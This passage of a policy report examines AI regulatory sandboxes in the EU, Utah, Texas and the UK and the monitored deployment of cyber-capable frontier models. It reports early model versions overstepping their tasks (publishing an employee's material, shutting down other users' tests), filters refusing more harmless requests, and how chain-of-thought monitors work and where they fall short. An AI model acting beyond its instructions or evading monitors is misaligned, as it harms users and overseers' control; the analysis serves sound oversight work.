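| Approval | Market surveillance authority; 30 days' silence usually counts as a yes | Terms agreed with the sandbox authority |
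| Time limit | Six months, plus up to six more | The same, unless the authority waives it |
| Consent | Needed in advance, except in some law enforcement tests | The same |
| Fines under the AI Act | Possible | None for a participant who follows the plan and guidance in good faith |
| Result | The provider reports the outcome to the authority | The authority writes an exit report |

The time limit matters because serious failures can be rare. Suppose the hospital's emergency department sees 100 patients a day, or about 18,000 in six months. If 1% are having a heart attack and a third of those are women, the test will include about 60 women with heart attacks. Even if the software ranked them all correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate under the 3/*n* rule would be about 1 in 20. A two-year test would lower the bound to about 1 in 80, but only a sandbox authority could allow one.

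### Consent in an emergency

Article 61 requires each patient's freely given consent before the test. The start-up must first explain the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience. It must also tell patients that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and how to ask staff to disregard the software's recommendation. Each patient gets a dated copy of the consent. Patients who withdraw can have their data deleted, but this doesn't affect work already done with it.

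These rules are hard to apply in an emergency department. A man who arrives unconscious cannot consent, and his legal representative, if he has one, may be an hour away. The Act makes an exception for some law enforcement tests, but not for medical emergencies. Patients who consent will tend to be those well enough to read a form, while triage mistakes are most dangerous for those who are not. If only half of the 60 women could consent, the upper bound after a test with no errors would rise to about 10%, and the women left out might be the ones the software gets wrong.

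If the product counts as a medical device, the start-up must also follow EU rules on clinical investigations. Those rules sometimes allow doctors to seek consent afterwards, when a patient's life is in danger and the study adds very little risk. The AI Act has no matching provision. Under the Europalov recitals, other law on real-world testing still applies, and the authority for the product concerned is expected to be involved. The start-up would therefore do well to settle the consent question with both authorities before writing the plan.

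### What the hospital has to do

The hospital is the deployer in this test. Under Article 60, the start-up must tell it everything relevant to its decision to take part and give it instructions for using the software. The two must also sign an agreement on who is responsible for what, such as who collects consent overnight and who calls the start-up when the screen freezes.

The hospital must also have people with suitable qualifications, training and authority oversee the test. The nurse in charge has to be free to ignore the ranking without asking a manager, and staff must be able to reverse or disregard anything the software recommends. A bank testing credit-scoring software can correct a wrong refusal the following week, but a hospital cannot undo a two-hour wait for a patient with a heart attack. The safest design is therefore to have nurses rank patients as usual and see the software's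 ranking only afterwards. This makes the test less realistic, since it reveals little about whether tired nurses would follow a bad ranking.

Hosting a test can expose the hospital to legal risk. The promise in *Article 57* not to impose fines depends on what "prospective providers" do, and it does not mention deployers. A careful hospital would ask the authority to confirm the hospital's position in writing.

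### When the authority can stop a project

If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears, the start-up must reduce it adequately. If the risk can't be reduced effectively, the authority can suspend the test or the start-up's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must then tell the EU's AI Office. The draft also allowed suspension when a company broke the conditions in its plan or asked to stop.

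An Illinois auditor will not have this power. Outside a sandbox, the start-up itself must fix the problem, suspend the test or end it. It also needs a procedure for recalling the software quickly. The market surveillance authority can inspect without warning.

But suspension ends only the test or the company's place in the sandbox. If the triage software is not a medical device, the start-up could leave, revise the software, do its own assessment and put it on sale. The authority would keep its ordinary powers over the product and would know from the sandbox which problems to check for. The draft required the sandbox authority to share what it had learned if market surveillance officials asked.

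### What participation is worth in law

*Article 57* protects a prospective provider from administrative fines for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The start-up may lose that protection if it leaves the software running at night when the plan allows only daytime tests. The protection covers breaches of another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance.

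For a small company, the second protection may be worth more. A provider of high-risk AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its duties under the AI Act, and for a small firm the lower figure is the limit. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Fines for the most serious breaches of data protection law can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, although a regulator must keep any fine proportionate. This gives the start-up good reason to want the data protection authority closely involved.

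The start-up is not protected from lawsuits by people it harms. If a patient has a heart attack in the waiting room because the software ranked her last, she can sue under ordinary liability law, even if the start-up followed the sandbox plan exactly. The Act's requirements also still apply. The authority agrees not to fine an honest participant for missing them, but the system must meet them before it goes on sale.

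At the end, the start-up can ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The authority also writes an exit report on what was done and learned. The draft gave the authority two months to deliver this report, which had to explain how the legal questions were resolved and record any serious incidents.

Neither document amounts to approval. A product made to the EU's harmonised standards has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it meets the requirements those standards cover. Leaving a sandbox gives no such presumption, but notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". A notified body might accept the start-up's heart attack tests without repeating them, or it might decide that one hospital was too few. A customer who reads "tested in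 a government sandbox" in the start-up's brochure should ask to see the exit report.

The customer may not get the report, because it can be published only if both the authority and the provider explicitly agree. Even the Commission needs the provider's agreement to read it. A start-up whose test went badly can therefore keep the report private, whereas an Illinois developer must publish at least a redacted copy of its audit. The draft allowed the authority to publish key findings that were not confidential. National authorities must also publish yearly reports, or extracts from them, on their sandboxes' results and incidents. Other companies could learn from these findings and reports without finding out which product had failed.

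### The AI Office's own sandbox

The 2026 amendments also allow, but don't require, the AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox. This sandbox would cover systems under Article 75(1) of the Act, mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* lists areas that legislators left with national authorities, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

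The triage start-up belongs in a national sandbox because it bought its model from another company. If that company had built a general office assistant on the same model, it could apply to the AI Office. Small firms and small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger, would have priority there.

### The Council's recommendation

On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of every kind, which the Commission had proposed on 9 September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal is not binding, and the Commission designed it for fields where EU law doesn't yet provide for sandboxes, so the triage start-up's rights and duties stay the same.

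In a statement reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, the Council says member states should set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable, how authorities protect confidential information and how a product reaches the market afterwards. They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The statement allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. A city might, for example, let a company test delivery robots on pavements where they are normally forbidden. These exemptions go further than an AI Act sandbox, where the rules still apply but participants who act in good faith are not fined for breaking them.

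### Could a frontier model enter a sandbox?

A frontier model could not enter a sandbox on its own, because sandboxes are for AI systems and the Act treats a general-purpose model as a component of a system. But the developer could apply with a chatbot or coding agent built on the model, and the AI Office's sandbox seems the most suitable. A large developer would have to wait behind smaller firms and could be charged the full cost.

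The plan would then cover that one product for a limited time. Officials might learn a lot about how the coding agent behaves in ten companies that test it. They would not necessarily see how the developer uses the same model internally, or how well it protects the weights. They also would not supervise the thousands of other businesses that build products on the model, each with its own instructions and tools. An audit limited to one product has the same weakness.

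The authority's power to stop the project would be just as narrow. It could end the test of the coding agent, but Article 57 gives it no power to halt the training of the next model. A developer might also argue that following the plan for its agent protects it from fines over the underlying model, because the protection covers "infringements of this Regulation" without distinguishing between systems and models. The AI Office should settle this before it admits anyone.

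The Commission already has other powers over the most capable models. In Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says that providers may not continue to develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission will make full use of its powers to enforce this. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, and it could do so without either company first applying for a sandbox.

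## What have the sandboxes run so far achieved?

An authority that runs an AI Act sandbox explains the law to participants but cannot set it aside. Spain and the UK's medicines regulator both offer guidance, from which companies learn how to comply. Some other sandboxes, including those in Utah and Texas, offer waivers, under which the authority agrees not to enforce certain rules against a participant for a time. Officials can then see what happens when those rules do not apply.

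### Guidance in Spain and the UK

Spain was the first EU country to open an AI Act sandbox. According to *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), 44 projects applied by the end of January 2025 and officials chose 12. Testing began that April, with the data protection and medicines agencies taking part. Officials wanted a varied group to learn about many sectors. The 12 included a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system, software that checks job applications, and a system that warns of trouble in crowds.

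The main public result is a set of guidelines that Spain's AI agency published in December 2025 on how to comply with the AI Act. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing by Marcelin, credits the guidelines to experience with the first 12 systems. Companies that never took part can use them too. But the guidelines do not show that any of the 12 systems became safer. To find that out, someone would have to compare the credit-scoring tool's mistakes before and after the project, or compare the 12 systems with those of the 32 rejected applicants.

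In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. It selected five products for a pilot in late 2024. The pilot mostly examined methods, such as how to test for invented facts in radiology reports drafted by software, and how to detect when a product becomes less accurate after it goes on sale. Its findings help the regulator decide what evidence to ask for, but taking part did not clear any product for sale.

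The agency opened a new round for mental health products on 23 November 2026 and is still taking applications. It runs this round with NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for. Some mental health chatbots legally count as medical devices and others do not, although a user may see little difference. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

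### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to sign regulatory mitigation agreements, in which the state promises not to enforce named rules while a company tests an AI product. The best-documented agreement covers Doctronic, a telehealth company whose software renews prescriptions. The terms appear in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties had signed by 24 October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

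The most important rule Utah relaxed is the ban on practising without a licence. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce it against Doctronic for renewals the software authorises. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber. Utah relaxed parts of telehealth law too, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Privacy and cybersecurity law still applies in full, and a patient harmed by the software can sue. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The office or the company can end it at any time for any reason.

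A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity, photographs the label on her medicine and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The software checks her answers against a prescription database. It then either sends a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is allowed to renew 192 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

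Doctors check less of the software's work as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state must be satisfied with the results of each phase before the next can begin, but the first phase is a small test. If the software made no dangerous mistakes with 250 patients, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on its rate of such mistakes at about 1 in 83. The drug list is also so long that 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a stricter requirement of 250 reviews for each class of drug, but the signed agreement requires 250 patients in all.

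In phase three, doctors would probably miss most rare errors. If the software made one dangerous renewal a month, a random sample of 5–10% of renewals would include one about every 10 to 20 months. Pharmacists and patients might notice sooner, and both can request a doctor's review.

### What the pilot found

About three months after the launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to the status note in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the software, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

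Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

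Out of 100 requests, the software would have renewed 72. The first doctor would have held back six or seven of those, and in about two cases neither doctor thought the information was good enough to renew. In phase two those renewals would already have reached the pharmacy. They might not have hurt anyone, since a doctor who asks for more information may simply be careful.

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the software does well, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review. Having doctors judge the same requests without seeing the software's recommendation would be more informative, because the state could then compare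 how often the software disagrees with doctors to how often doctors disagree with each other.

The software passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor instead of renewing the prescription, and the doctor considered it too cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but the company would need to repeat the safety tests, because the earlier results came from a more cautious version.

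### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, saying nobody had consulted the board before the pilot began. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) adds that members worried about particular drugs on the list and about who would be liable for a mistake. The AI office's director, Zach Boyd, told them that individual doctors could not opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

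The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. They also noted that specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The first argument is strong for phase one, but it does not apply to the later phases, in which the software would act before a doctor had looked at the case.

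The objections had some effect. Boyd's office set up a joint working group with the board. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the office examined whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's existing health record before renewing a prescription. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The pilot was still in phase one after about seven months.

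Utah has meanwhile admitted more companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots the state announced on 5 October. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's system will prescribe certain acne drugs, which is a larger step than renewing a drug a doctor has already chosen. Clinicians will oversee all three in phases. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

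### Texas and the federal proposal

Texas included a sandbox in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can let a company test a system for up to 36 months without a licence or authorisation that Texas would otherwise require. The attorney general may not pursue the company for breaking a rule the state has waived. Participants report every quarter, and the Act's own bans still apply, including the one on building AI to encourage self-harm. Texas cannot have complete results from a test that uses the full 36 months before 2029.

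The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for a two-year waiver from a federal regulation. The company could renew the waiver for up to ten years in total. The office would report to Congress on the rules it had waived, so that Congress could consider changing them permanently. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and does not appear to have become law.

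If a company builds its business on a ten-year waiver, officials may find it hard to restore the rule, even if the evidence favours doing so. Utah's limit of 12 months plus one extension makes this problem less likely, but it gives officials less time to notice rare harms.

### What the evidence from finance measures

The best causal evidence comes from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. The FCA can relax some of its own rules for participants but cannot set aside legislation, so its scheme falls between the two designs. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche examined whether joining the sandbox helped financial technology firms raise money.

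The FCA picks promising applicants that investors might have funded anyway, so simply comparing participants with other firms would be misleading. Because the FCA admits firms in batches, the economists could instead compare firms that had already entered with firms admitted later through the same selection process. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by about 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

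The comparison is good but not perfect, since firms may apply just as their business is about to grow quickly. It also measures the benefit to firms rather than the safety of their customers. A firm that sells unsuitable loans through a clever app may attract investors for years before borrowers start to default. The economists thought the sandbox helped partly by giving investors information about firms they knew little about. But investors might overestimate a firm if they treat its place in the sandbox as proof that its product works.

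More recent figures from the FCA have the same limitation. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026) reports that about 71% of past participants were still active in September 2026. The finding is preliminary, and the FCA is still checking whether the products that firms tested remain in use. Ahern notes that little empirical research exists on the effects of sandboxes in general, and that policymakers around the world have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition.

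### How many EU countries have one?

When Ahern surveyed the EU's member states in June 2025, only Spain had a working AI Act sandbox. Five others were preparing one, four had announced that they intended to, and 16 had published no detailed plans. Her lists leave out Greece. Marcelin used the same count in 2026, but other countries may have opened sandboxes since the survey. Finland, for example, had planned to have its rules in force by February 2026. Countries have until August 2027 to set up a sandbox.

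Inexperience with sandboxes in general does not explain the shortage, since Ahern counted 19 member states with one for financial technology. A financial regulator mostly supervises firms in a field it knows, while an AI sandbox may receive a crowd-warning system one month and a medical telephone service the next. It needs staff who understand the software, as well as good contacts with other regulators.

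### Will companies shop for the laxest sandbox?

Ahern warns that companies may choose the country whose officials ask the fewest questions. Companies could hardly do this in the EU while it had only one working sandbox. The United States offers a better test, because Doctronic did choose among states. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company picked Utah because it had the "most mature AI sandbox" and was friendly to technology, but also because its officials wanted data. Doctronic has also talked to officials in other states, including Texas and Arizona. So companies do compare regulators, although Doctronic's choice does not show that they prefer the most careless one. A company may prefer an official who knows the subject and decides quickly to one who never objects.

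The EU replies that common rules now apply and that no EU country can offer what Utah offered Doctronic. Ahern wrote before the Commission adopted those rules, which meet part of her concern.

The common rules do not settle how strictly officials interpret the law. One authority might accept a nurse's glance at a screen as adequate human oversight, while another demands a written check. If authorities in other countries then rely on the first one's results, the lenient interpretation could spread. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities can still reach their own view, and they will need to if the common rules are to prevent companies from shopping for the most lenient authority.

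### Or will they stay away?

Ahern also worries that companies will see no reason to join. They have to show officials their trade secrets and their mistakes, they can still be sued, and they leave without a presumption of conformity. Advisers have told her that larger companies may prefer to pay for legal advice, apply the standards and assess themselves. A company that wants only a quick answer can ask the AI Office's help desk.

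Demand for sandboxes looks strong so far. Spain had more than three applicants for every place, although that was a single round in one country. The FCA's sandbox and a related advice service received 130 applications in 2024, 194 in 2025 and more than 194 in the first half of 2026. In the FCA's latest figures, 37% of applications involved AI. But the FCA can relax some of its rules, so a sandbox that offered only guidance might not attract as many firms. The EU's delay of its duties for high-risk AI may also weaken demand for a while, because companies have less need for help with rules that do not yet apply.

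The greater difficulty may be that participation is voluntary, so even if a sandbox is popular, officials may never get to examine the systems they most want to see. Small firms with uncertain products have the most to gain from free advice, while a large company with a weak product and good lawyers can avoid the scrutiny by staying out.

### Do regulators learn, or do companies get publicity?

Critics see sandboxes as a way to promote companies and loosen rules while appearing cautious. Utah's experience offers some evidence for this view. Its officials accepted a company's argument that licensing law stood in the way of a useful product, then approved further pilots of the same kind. Doctronic gained national attention, and Oskowitz has called the software "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a claim that five months of small-scale data cannot support. However, the agreement forbids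 the company to mention it in advertising without permission and states that Utah does not endorse the product.

Utah's officials say the purpose of the state's sandbox is to find out which rules are needed. Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, says the state lets companies test products under customised oversight while it studies where to regulate more. Publishing the agreement and the results supports that claim, because outsiders can check and criticise what the state learned. Ahern suggests that the EU should likewise make exit reports centrally available.

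A sandbox is better judged by whether it has ever led officials to change a rule or stop a product. In 2025 Utah passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to tell users they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data. The AI office had studied these chatbots and helped develop the law, but it relied more on research and consultation than on results from a finished trial. Spain's guidelines explain existing rules without changing them. Utah can cancel its agreement with Doctronic but has not done so, even when most of the state's medical board asked for a suspension.

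The clearest case of a sandbox hindering a product comes from Norway, where the data protection authority runs a sandbox that only gives guidance. The welfare agency wanted a model to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, so it could avoid calling them to unnecessary meetings. The sandbox project concluded that the agency had a legal basis for using such a model, but that it was unclear whether it had one for training the model on the records of people who had already gone back to work. Legislators would have to decide how far the state may reuse its citizens' health histories, and the agency learned this before it had put the model into use.

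## What does monitored deployment ask of providers and deployers?

A sandbox project ends on an agreed date, but a hospital may use its triage software for ten years. Monitored deployment covers that longer period. The provider limits who may use the system and what it may do, observes how people use it, reports serious incidents, and keeps the ability to restrict or withdraw it.

Some of these parts can substitute for others. A provider that has checked every customer can block fewer uses than one that sells to anyone. But both need observation, since even a trusted customer may have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Observation achieves little if the provider can't then close the account.

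Two releases in 2026 combined the parts of monitored deployment in different ways. Both involved models that are very good at finding security flaws in software, an ability as useful to attackers as to defenders.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners that received access, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to scan and secure their own systems and open-source software. Nobody else could buy the model. Anthropic chose to withhold it although its safety policy did not require this,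 as it explained in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic used classifiers, small programs that sort text or a model's internal activity into categories, to watch for three kinds of cyber work:

- prohibited use, such as writing a computer worm, which hardly anyone does for a good reason
- high-risk dual use, such as developing an exploit, a working method of attacking through a flaw
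- dual use, such as searching for flaws, which defenders do every day

Anthropic did not block exchanges that classifiers flagged in these categories, because blocking them would have interfered with the partners' work. It kept real-time safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, then, safety depended mainly on choosing the right partners. If a thief had taken over an engineer's account at a partner, the classifiers might have alerted Anthropic but would not have stopped the thief from getting attack code.

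On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that checking and repairing them had become the slow part of the work.

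Later that month, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. It sold Fable 5 to the public with blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant blocks lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. Governments can also cut off access. Anthropic said in a statement that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models.

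By October, Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models through a standing application scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each applicant must prove:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals who verify their identity and describe their work |
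| Red Team Access | Developing exploits; authorised break-in tests | Organisations with evidence of professional testing work, background checks and controlled devices; up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations that Anthropic reviews together with the US government; up to 25 users |

Members of Project Glasswing moved to the highest tier. The scheme has replaced a short list of well-known companies with a procedure that a freelance researcher can use. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, which is long enough to check an applicant's identity but leaves little time to investigate how they will use the model.

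### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, to the public but held back some of the model's functions. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level under the company's safety rules. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

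Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for security work, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. These customers got the model with its full cyber safeguards. Advanced security work was open only to a small group of testers, whom OpenAI did not name in *Path to Astra* (2026). Approved defenders would get access later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

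OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is dangerous, compared with 92% under the Daybreak Blue tier. For red-teaming, in which defenders attack a system with its owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of tasks in a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, so the tier allows more of some kinds of work but keeps limits on others.

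Another tier, Daybreak Red, is for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. In November, OpenAI gave some Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research on software flaws. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that requests sent through the programming interface must come from approved networks by default. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company has also supplied cyber models to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

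Both companies ended up with tiers of access, but they started differently. Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, so only someone with a partner's access could exploit a failed safeguard. OpenAI gave ordinary users Astra's other abilities immediately, but its safeguards have to hold against anyone with a subscription.

### How a provider watches a model in use

Providers can examine single messages, the account that sends them, or everything an agent does during a task.

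OpenAI monitors messages in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a slower model checks whether a reply breaks the company's rules and blocks it if so. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activations. If they suggest a harmful reply is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to continue.

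Stricter filters also block more harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

An attacker can ask for a harmful program in many harmless-looking pieces, so OpenAI also reviews accounts. A user who repeatedly tries to link exploits together may face closer monitoring, then stricter blocks, and in serious cases a ban. Some users reach the model through another company's product. The start-up with the triage software, for example, can label its traffic by end user, so that OpenAI could act against one nurse's stolen login without cutting off the hospital.

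An agent can do damage even if its user means no harm. Suppose an employee asks one to free up space on a server, and it deletes the backups. Each command might look ordinary, so the monitor has to compare the whole sequence with the request. OpenAI's system reads the agent's chain of thought, actions and messages for signs that the agent has gone beyond its instructions. It can pause or end the work automatically. In some products the user can then review the actions and decide whether to resume, but a task run through the API may end without that option.

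The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so a harmful action may be over before the monitor reacts. The monitor also relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it found this reasoning less revealing in Astra than in the previous model.

### Use inside the company

Anthropic employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Before that, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. It had never held such a review before.

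Early versions still caused problems during internal testing and use. One posted an employee's technical material on a public web page, though the employee had not wanted it published. Another, asked to stop one test, shut down every other user's similar tests. Customers could not have noticed either event or complained about it. During internal testing and use, one company controls all five parts of monitored deployment, because it chooses the users, sets the limits and decides whether something counts as an incident.

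After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened its rules for its own staff. Astra models must now pass behavioural tests before internal use, and staff use them under restrictions at first. OpenAI monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused work that did not meet these rules until it did. Outsiders learn about such measures mostly from the company, although California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use, and Illinois will require the same from January.

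### What the AI Act asks of the hospital and the start-up

Under the EU's AI Act, monitoring becomes a legal duty for high-risk systems, in practice once the Act's other high-risk rules start to apply.

Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to follow the instructions, oversee the system and keep logs. The people who oversee it must have the training, authority and support to overrule it. If the hospital controls the input data, that data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. The hospital's six-month duty to keep logs covers only logs it controls. The start-up is responsible for logs on its own servers, so the contract between them should settle who holds what. The hospital must also tell patients that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

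If the hospital has reason to think the software may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the start-up and the market surveillance authority. The hospital can realistically suspend use only if enough nurses can still sort patients by hand.

Article 72 requires the start-up, as provider, to have a post-market monitoring plan. The start-up must actively collect and analyse data on how the product performs throughout its life, including data from deployers, and check that the product still meets the Act's requirements.

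The provider is better placed than any one customer to notice rare errors. Suppose the software wrongly gives a low ranking to 1% of women with heart attacks. A hospital that sees 60 such women in six months would expect fewer than one error. If the start-up collects results from 20 such hospitals, it would expect about 12 errors among 1,200 women, enough to notice a pattern. But it will find them only if the hospitals record what happened to each patient after triage and share that information.

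### After a death in the waiting room

Article 73 sets out what happens after a serious incident, which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that the system caused directly or indirectly. Suppose the software ranks a woman with chest pain last, the nurse accepts the ranking, and the woman dies. This could be a serious incident despite the nurse's decision, because the software may have contributed indirectly to the death.

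The hospital must tell the start-up immediately, and then the authority and any importer or distributor. The start-up must report to the authority as soon as it establishes or suspects that the software played a part in the death, and no later than 10 days after learning of the death. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate, but it may not change the software in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authority. An engineer who fixes the fault before then could therefore put the company in breach, even if the fix protects the next patient. The safer course is to switch the software off and keep a copy.

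If the product is a medical device, the start-up reports the death under medical-device law, which also allows 10 days. The start-up would then report under Article 73 only if the incident breached rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination.

When a provider finds that its system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. National authorities can order this if the provider does not act.

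### Deadlines for the most capable models

The model company has separate duties if its model may pose systemic risks. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The company must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model and its hardware from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. For companies that sign it, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the reporting deadlines in days.

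| What happened | High-risk system, Article 73 | Model with systemic risk, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

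Under the Code, a company updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

American states set shorter deadlines for a narrower group of events. New York and Illinois will give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A 24-hour deadline applies if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of a critical safety incident, which would not cover the death in the waiting room, includes injury or death after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

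A short reporting deadline does not guarantee early warning, because it usually runs from when the company discovers the incident. A developer that reviews its agents' logs once a month can report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it but four weeks after it happened.

### Who is responsible along the chain?

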